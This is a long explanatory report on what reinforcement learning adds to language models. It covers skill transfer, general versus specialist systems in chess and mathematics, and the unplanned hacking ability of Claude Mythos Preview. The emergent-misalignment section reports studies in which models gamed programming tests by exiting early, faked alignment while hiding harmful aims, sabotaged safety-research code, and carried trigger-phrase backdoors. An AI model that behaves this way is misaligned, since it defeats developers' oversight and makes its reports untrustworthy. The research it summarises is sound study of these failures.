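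A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers also improved on longer ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, they solved nearly 70 per cent of those with five numbers and about 40 per cent of those with six. They learned to use arrangements of operations that the researchers had removed from the training puzzles.

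*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. Models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. If a model had seen examples of two-problem chains before RL, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each kind of small problem. This conflicts with an earlier study in which RL taught a model to combine separate skills, so the outcome may depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

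The most direct look at what changes comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RL on 120 AIME problems, then let the base model write the solutions while borrowing some tokens from the trained one. They borrowed a token wherever the two models' most probable choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time:

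| Who writes the solution | Success with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, borrowing about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

The opening word alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain, because the RL-trained model usually began with it and the base model reasoned better after it. The borrowed tokens together recovered 90.5 per cent, so the base model could do most of the reasoning itself but was poor at a few decisions about how to proceed. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers did not help on these problems, so RL had done more than strengthen its existing preferences. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of both models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL-trained model alone.

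On this evidence, RL mostly changes how often a model uses what it learned in pre-training, and sometimes brings out solutions or combinations that were too rare to matter before. Nearly all the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and much less RL than the leading companies use, so the balance may differ in the largest models.

The distinction also matters less in practice than it might seem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any solution is already "in" the base model in the sense that enough attempts would produce it. But a solution is only useful if it appears within a realistic number of attempts. On long tasks, greater reliability at each step can produce an ability that was practically absent, just as it can make an exact-match score jump. Over 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 98 per cent raises the chance of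 finishing without a mistake from about 1 to 67 per cent.

### One bit for thousands of tokens

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL will give models fewer unexpected abilities than pre-training did. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he starts from how much information each method supplies. A pass-or-fail result gives a model at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable result carries less. When a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, each result carries 0.47 bits on average, and when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, each carries 0.08 bits.

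In pre-training, the model receives the correct answer after predicting each token. Ord estimates that this supplies up to 16 bits of information per token at the beginning and about 3 for most of training. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its only reward, which supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens during a long task, the figure is a hundred times lower.

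DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero wrote 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, so it received about 5.3 million verdicts, at one bit each. At 3 bits per token, its pre-training supplied about 44 trillion bits, roughly eight million times as much.

Ord infers that RL is good at taking a model very far in a narrow field but poor at making it general. He points to DeepMind's agents for Atari video games, where training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training covered thousands of subjects that developers had no particular interest in, so better scores on the tests they ran tended to come with gains in areas they had not tested. Ord expects that as developers rely more on RL, progress on their chosen benchmarks will be a weaker sign of progress elsewhere.

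Computer scientist Andrew Ng similarly writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that to teach a model to use a web browser, for example, developers build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls this work piecemeal and laborious, but he expects rapid progress from it.

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in his argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less in pre-training. Developers can also provide more information by rewarding partial success. Finally, some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use, while knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful.

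The experiments on what RL changes support a stronger reply: a model that already knows the mathematics needs little information to learn when to use it. Two thirds of a megabyte is too little to teach a model mathematics, but it was enough to raise R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold. Some of the decisions that RL reinforces, such as checking a result before relying on it, are also useful in many fields. The small amount of information therefore limits how much new knowledge RL can add, but not how many existing skills a few changed habits can affect. In 2026, Anthropic found a hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview that it had not specifically trained, which also counts against the prediction that surprises will become rare.

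### Do the gains reach other fields?

RL on mathematics has had mixed effects on language models' other skills, which should also improve if the training mainly teaches general habits of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but this did not predict how their other skills would change, since on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other skills.

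Cheng's team explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a network chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and the change spreads to any question that the network represents in a similar way. The score on such a question rises if the same strategy works there and falls if the question needs a strategy that training has suppressed. The outcome depends on the network's tendencies before RL as well as on the training problems, which would explain why training on the same problems can affect two models differently.

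Training on worked solutions often did more damage than RL. When the researchers fine-tuned the same two models on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all the tasks outside mathematics and Qwen got worse on many of them. RL may preserve more of a model's other abilities because the model learns from its own answers and can keep any approach that works, whereas fine-tuning trains it to copy the one approach in each example.

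DeepSeek's records show how little RL on checkable tasks did for open-ended requests. R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company built a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. One stage applied RL mainly to reasoning tasks. The final stage added rewards from a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Guo and colleagues report these scores before and after each:

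| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL on reasoning | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Before the final RL stage | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| After the final RL stage | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning added 15 points in mathematics and fewer than six on open-ended requests. The model improved greatly on open-ended requests only when its rewards covered them. Part of that gain may be stylistic, because AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge the responses.

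Rewards for open-ended work are also easier to exploit. A program can check work by running code or comparing numbers, but no program can reliably tell whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is wise. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell.

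Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* also reports that models struggle in ambiguous situations with no clearly right move. RL with checkable rewards is likely to produce such a gap, because it gives models practice only on tasks that have a checker. The gap is hard to measure, though, because tasks without a reliable checker are also hard to test. It may narrow as people find ways to check tasks that used to need human judgement. DeepSeek excluded proofs in 2025, for instance, but a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

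### Narrow training can change the whole model

Narrow training can have unwanted effects far beyond the skill being trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises. In each example, a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions, threats or advice about anything except code.

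The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended dangerous or illegal acts. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, about 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

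A control experiment suggests that the deception mattered more than the faulty code. The researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. In pre-training text, people who secretly plant security flaws probably express other harmful intentions too, while teachers who demonstrate flaws do not. Fine-tuning on the original examples may therefore have strengthened a general tendency to write like a malicious person, because that was one way to make those examples more probable.

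In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present but seemed normal without it, so a test that didn't include the trigger could easily miss the change.

Betley's team used fine-tuning on chosen examples, not RL. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that RL can have a similar effect. They gave a pre-trained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models and where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the checker counted as success. This earned the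 model its reward without solving the task, so RL reinforced the trick.

As the model learned to cheat, it also became worse on tests of behaviour that had never earned a reward. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning showed an intention to appear aligned while hiding harmful aims in about half of its responses. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, although they had not trained it to sabotage anything. These rates are not estimates for ordinary models, because the researchers had made cheating more likely by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks.

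When the instructions during RL said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits the result with the computer security class. In both cases, the same act had wider effects when the model learned it as a betrayal of the user or developer.

A Go program trained on bad moves would only become worse at Go. A language model uses the same parameters to write code, give advice and describe its own goals, so a change learned in one of these activities can affect the others. In Anthropic's experiment, ordinary safety training used RL to reward good behaviour in conversations. The model then gave acceptable answers to chat-like questions but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

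## Specialists and general models at the same tasks

Reinforcement learning has helped general models compete in fields where only specialised systems used to be competitive. In competition mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within a year of the latter's best-known result. In chess, however, the best general models in an October 2026 test still played far below grandmaster level, while specialised programs have been beating grandmasters for decades. Protein design now combines both kinds of system, and one of the best tools for forecasting hurricanes is a specialised weather model.

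### A text model that could play chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained to follow written instructions. When a user typed the moves of a chess game in standard notation, the model continued the text with a move. Slatton (2023) estimated its strength at about 1,800 Elo. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1,700, lost to one rated 2,000, and never tried an illegal move. Slatton had earlier hoped GPT-4 would reach about 1,000 Elo, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Carlini (2023) points out in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until that week, every machine-learning system that was good at chess had needed a design made for games.

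The training text may be part of the explanation. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in this notation, and only games between players rated 1,800 or higher. But the statement is about GPT-4, which played badly in Slatton's test. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish's easiest setting, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct again did far better than all the others. Dynomight suggests that it may have trained on more chess games, that its design may suit chess, that different kinds of training data may compete, or that instruction training destroys a skill that large models have after pre-training. The last suggestion can't fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct also had instruction training.

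### A transformer that only plays chess

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can play much better than this when trained only on chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This gave them 15.3 billion examples, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to label. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. It receives a position and a move, and returns a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances.

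To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the best expected result, without looking further ahead. With about 30 legal moves and 79 tokens per run, this takes roughly 1.3 × 10¹² operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second.

In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues think that humans may resign lost positions that programs would play on, that programs may be better at punishing the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes, or that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 1,755 against programs. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the transformer solved 95.4 per cent and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct 66.5 per cent. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting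 positions had appeared in the transformer's training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that shows how much specialised programs gain from search. It included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero:

| Program | Elo choosing by move probabilities | Elo choosing by estimated results | Elo with 400 simulations per move |
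|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer | – | 2,299 | – |

Even this short search added 440 to 693 points. Zahavy and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero is about 1,000 points stronger with search than when it plays from its move probabilities alone.

Because the transformer receives only the current position, it could switch between plans without finishing the game when several moves all looked certain to win. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such cases, so the ratings reflect a small amount of help from Stockfish.

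Ruoss and colleagues argue that this kind of training is unlikely to produce dangerous surprises. It needs an expert to supply the answers, and the network is unlikely to become much better than that expert. The transformer has the same basic design as GPT-3 but is as narrow as AlphaZero. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives another example, a Llama language model that reached an estimated 2,630 Elo after training on chess.

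### General models against engines

General models played surprisingly poor chess for some time after 2023. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. A model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, but received no record of the game so far. Only models with reasoning training scored above 50 per cent. Models without it won 0.7 per cent of their games on average, and 72 per cent of their games ended because they failed to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly giving invalid moves.

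Kolasani and colleagues then tested a few of the strongest models against an engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3 did best, reaching about 758 Elo on a low reasoning setting. That is about 1,000 points below GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the rating scales and tests were different. The older model could continue a full list of moves, and people have published millions of games in that format.

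Progress since then has been fast. An OpenAI model won a 2025 chess tournament between eight language models (BBC, *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*). *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ratings on the platform that had hosted the tournament. Their written reasoning referred to ideas such as pawn structure and king safety.

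The best comparison with specialists comes from Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They had each model play 32 games against eight engines of known strength and converted the results to the Lichess scale. Elo's formula then gives an expected score against a typical grandmaster:

| Player | Rating | Expected score against the median grandmaster |
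|---|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2,987 | 81% |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 | 50% |
| Queen (a language model joined to the Leela network) | 2,697 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 0.5% |

The figure for the Leela network comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026). The network has only 240 million parameters, and Leela is much stronger when it searches. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, often cost more than $15 per game.

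These ratings are rough because they are based on only 32 games per model. A different leaderboard rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869 in April (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, so the newest general models may be stronger.

General models do poorly on new chess positions even when they have plenty of time. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (December 2025) has 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move. At publication, every leading model solved fewer than 40 per cent of them. Five human players rated between 1,700 and 2,400 each tried a sample of 20. The best two got 75 per cent right, one of them averaging two minutes per puzzle.

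### Joining the two kinds of system

Queen, the hybrid in the table, shows what a language model can do with a specialist inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues connected the Leela network to a general language model with 3 billion parameters and trained it in three stages:

1. The connecting layers learned to extract information about the board from the Leela network. A program generated the practice questions and answers, such as which pieces would attack a certain square after a given series of moves.
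2. The model trained on about 8,400 chess explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this point, its rating was 1,782.
3. In each of seven rounds, the model explained the positions that would follow its three most promising moves. A second language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, Stockfish helped to filter out bad ones, and the model trained on the rest.

The third stage resembles AlphaZero's cycle of search and training, but uses written explanations instead of move probabilities. It added 915 points, but Queen still plays worse than Leela, the network it contains, evidently because some of Leela's knowledge is lost when it is put into words.

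The researchers tested how much the Leela network mattered by replacing it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. This version lost all its games. They ran the test after the second stage, so it does not show how the finished Queen would play without Leela, although Novaknown's headline implies that it does.

Queen finds better moves than GPT-5.6 Sol but is worse at explaining them. On a scale from 1 to 5, Queen scored 2.76 for its use of chess concepts and Sol scored 3.61. Sol was the judge and may have favoured its own style. Still, Sol's knowledge of chess seems better suited to discussing the game than to winning it.

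General models have a clear advantage in games that nobody has prepared them for. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. AlphaZero could not play these games, because it needs to be given the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. One run scored 99.9 per cent and cost $19,000.

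### Mathematics: the specialist's short lead

In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. They scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaProof trained much as AlphaZero did, but was rewarded for accepted proofs instead of won games.

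AlphaProof therefore had a perfectly reliable reward, but people had to translate the contest problems into formal language for it. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. Mathematicians had to grade the proofs, because no program could check them as Lean had checked AlphaProof's. But the models could draw on written mathematics, most of which is not in a formal language.

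By September 2026, one general model could solve problems much harder than those in the Olympiad. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the test as 50 problems that would take most mathematicians several weeks. The same model writes software, browses the web and does office work.

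General models now also use the specialists' formal language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how he found it with Claude, the company's general model. Alpöge guided the approach but says Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

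The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. But a computer could check it, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Claude therefore had both the exact checker that made AlphaProof reliable and a general model's knowledge of mathematical writing.

### Proteins and hurricanes

Protein design is harder to check than mathematics, because someone has to make each protein and test it in a laboratory. The usual tools are specialised models trained on the sequences and structures of known proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could do this work by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report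 in Nature.

Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. The experiment therefore shows that a general model can direct protein design, but not that it could do so without specialised models. The success rate may matter more to a laboratory than the cost of running either kind of model, because the laboratory also pays for the proteins that fail.

Specialised models still lead in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind trained its model on reconstructions of past weather and records of past storms, with what the weather did next as the right answer for each example. AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry, in *The AI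 Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), compared it with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about equally well.

A specialist weather model produces a forecast by running one network repeatedly, without long written reasoning, and it can do nothing outside weather. A language model would struggle to replace it, because the state of the atmosphere consists of an enormous number of measurements that people rarely write about. A general model could explain a forecast or help write forecasting software, but its training text contains little from which it could learn to make a forecast.

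### What decides whether a general model catches up

Checkable answers help a general model catch up with specialists, because they allow its developers to use reinforcement learning. But they are not enough on their own, since specialists are still ahead in chess and weather forecasting, where it is easy to check who won a game or whether a forecast was right.

The amount and content of the relevant text also matter. Mathematicians write down their reasoning step by step, whereas a chess record lists the moves but leaves out nearly all the calculation behind them. Ruoss and colleagues had to create 15.3 billion evaluations to teach a transformer what those records omit.

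Chess also rewards fast, exact search, which language models do badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of a position cover 24 moves on average, counting both players' moves, and Queen's cover 30. Sol's hidden reasoning may cover many more, but a model that has to write out its analysis token by token can't come close to Stockfish's millions of positions per second. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes work by Schultz and colleagues in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level. It needed to examine far fewer positions than an engine does, closer to the number a human player considers.

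Mathematics also requires search, but someone who has found the right approach to a proof can ignore most of the alternatives. In a sharp chess position, however, a plausible plan may fail because of a single reply several moves later, and a player who overlooks that reply loses.

General models may be weak at chess mainly because nobody has tried very hard to make them strong. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models on mathematics and programming, but few to train them on chess, whose broader significance Epoch AI calls low. A chess engine could check any number of a model's practice moves, but until a company gives a leading model as much practice in chess as in mathematics, we won't know how much of the gap comes from slow search and how much from lack of training.

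General models can also write specialised programs, though not yet the best ones. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model had an hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best, but they won only 7 per cent of their games against the three strongest programs written by people.

For many purposes, a general model can use a specialist instead of matching its performance. A model that can run software can start Stockfish and play its moves, just as GPT-6.2 worked with specialised protein models. The general model's abilities then depend on the tools it can access as well as on its training.

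## Claude Mythos Preview and its unplanned hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was much better at breaking into software than any earlier model, and said it would not release it to the public. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic and others already tested models for hacking ability, so the surprise was how good the model was and how soon it reached that level.

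Outsiders can't check the claim about training, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training that taught the skill indirectly. A model that practises programming learns a lot about what goes wrong in programs. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the improvements that make a model better at repairing security flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

### What the model could do

Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities (flaws that make software insecure) in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) for some of them. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the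 faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The model can't have learned about these flaws from its training text, because nobody had known about them.

The researchers gave the model a program on an isolated computer and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

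Users didn't need to be security experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. The model could not always turn a flaw into a working exploit, though, and failed to do so with one it found in software that keeps cloud customers separate from each other.

### From crashes to working exploits

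The largest measured gain came in a test on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a standard version of the test with 250 attempts. If the 181 successes come from that version, the success rate was 72 per cent.

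The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a success was not a complete attack on a real user. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

Anthropic also has its models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program:

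| Worst result | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Minor crashes slightly more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. An exploit usually takes several steps, so a moderate gain in reliability at each step could explain the difference.

A test that gives partial credit shows some progress before Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which takes 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and divides exploiting them into 16 capabilities. Every model could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to get further, but it never gained full control. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so in the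 same setup. Someone who counted the intermediate capabilities would have seen the skill developing in Opus 4.6, but the benchmark came out only after Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview launched, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability.

### Two versions under one name

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for hacking skills since 2023. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts.

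AISI also built two simulated networks. The Last Ones imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the later results:

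| Model | The Last Ones, complete takeovers | Cooling Tower, complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each version made ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes could be luck. But the later version completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and did much better than the early one on other hacking tests. The early version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so some people who saw no difference between the two companies' models were comparing GPT-5.5 with a version Anthropic had already improved on.

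Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The results could also understate the model's ability, because it was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures how unusual the model was by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a modified form of the method behind Epoch's general index. Scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because GPT-5.5 came from another company and was also ahead, part of the advance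 was probably not specific to Anthropic.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't say exactly by how much. Its six longest tasks take experts between 8 and 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

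Anthropic looked at general ability mainly to check whether AI was already speeding up its own research. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models' scores on its version of Epoch's general index and another to its later models' scores, then divided the second slope by the first. For example, if scores had risen by 15 points a year and then by 30, the ratio would be 2. The actual ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the change between the lines.

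The range is wide because the later line is based on very few models, only two in one case. Mythos Preview's score therefore strongly affects the ratio, and that score is uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly. Since Claude Opus 4.7 later scored close to the old line, Mythos Preview may have been an exception rather than the start of a faster trend.

Anthropic attributes the jump to advances by its human researchers. It interviewed them and concluded that they had made these advances without much help from AI. It keeps the details secret, though it gave outside reviewers some additional information. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and Anthropic estimates that the model makes overall progress less than twice as fast.

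Claude Mythos Preview's scores also jumped outside security, which supports Anthropic's account that its hacking skill came from better programming and reasoning. Special training in hacking would more likely have raised only the security scores.

### What the sceptics dispute

The model did much worse on curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, describes a scan that someone with access to the model ran for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security flaws, and nearly all of them were real.

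Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than those tools, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that one program may not be representative. He also considered modern AI tools far better than traditional ones.

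Fort (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested whether smaller models could recognise some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. Fort works at AISLE, which sells a competing service. He gave eight models the faulty piece of code from FreeBSD, another operating system, with some background information, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. When he repeated the test with the OpenBSD flaw, one model identified the whole problem.

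Anthropic's model had to search entire programs, whereas these models were given the right piece of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they were also given hints about what to look for. In a later test, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that raises so many false alarms is of little use for searching a large program unless something else checks its findings. Fort agrees, and argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

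Epoch AI resolves much of the dispute by separating the skill of finding vulnerabilities from that of writing exploits. It finds clear evidence of a large advance only in writing exploits. Earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use, so companies may have found more flaws because they searched more. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantages in searching are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

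In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the data that would let others check. Anthropic said it withheld the data because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed when it announced the model.

### A known danger that came early

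Hacking was an obvious ability to test for, unlike GPT-2's French, which nobody had reason to look for. AISI had been testing for it for three years, and Anthropic already had the crash test and the Firefox flaws. But unlike AlphaGo's early victory, hacking ability was not what the developers were aiming for.

The tests gave little warning of how soon the skill would appear. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. This was true, but Opus 4.6 was no longer the company's best model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

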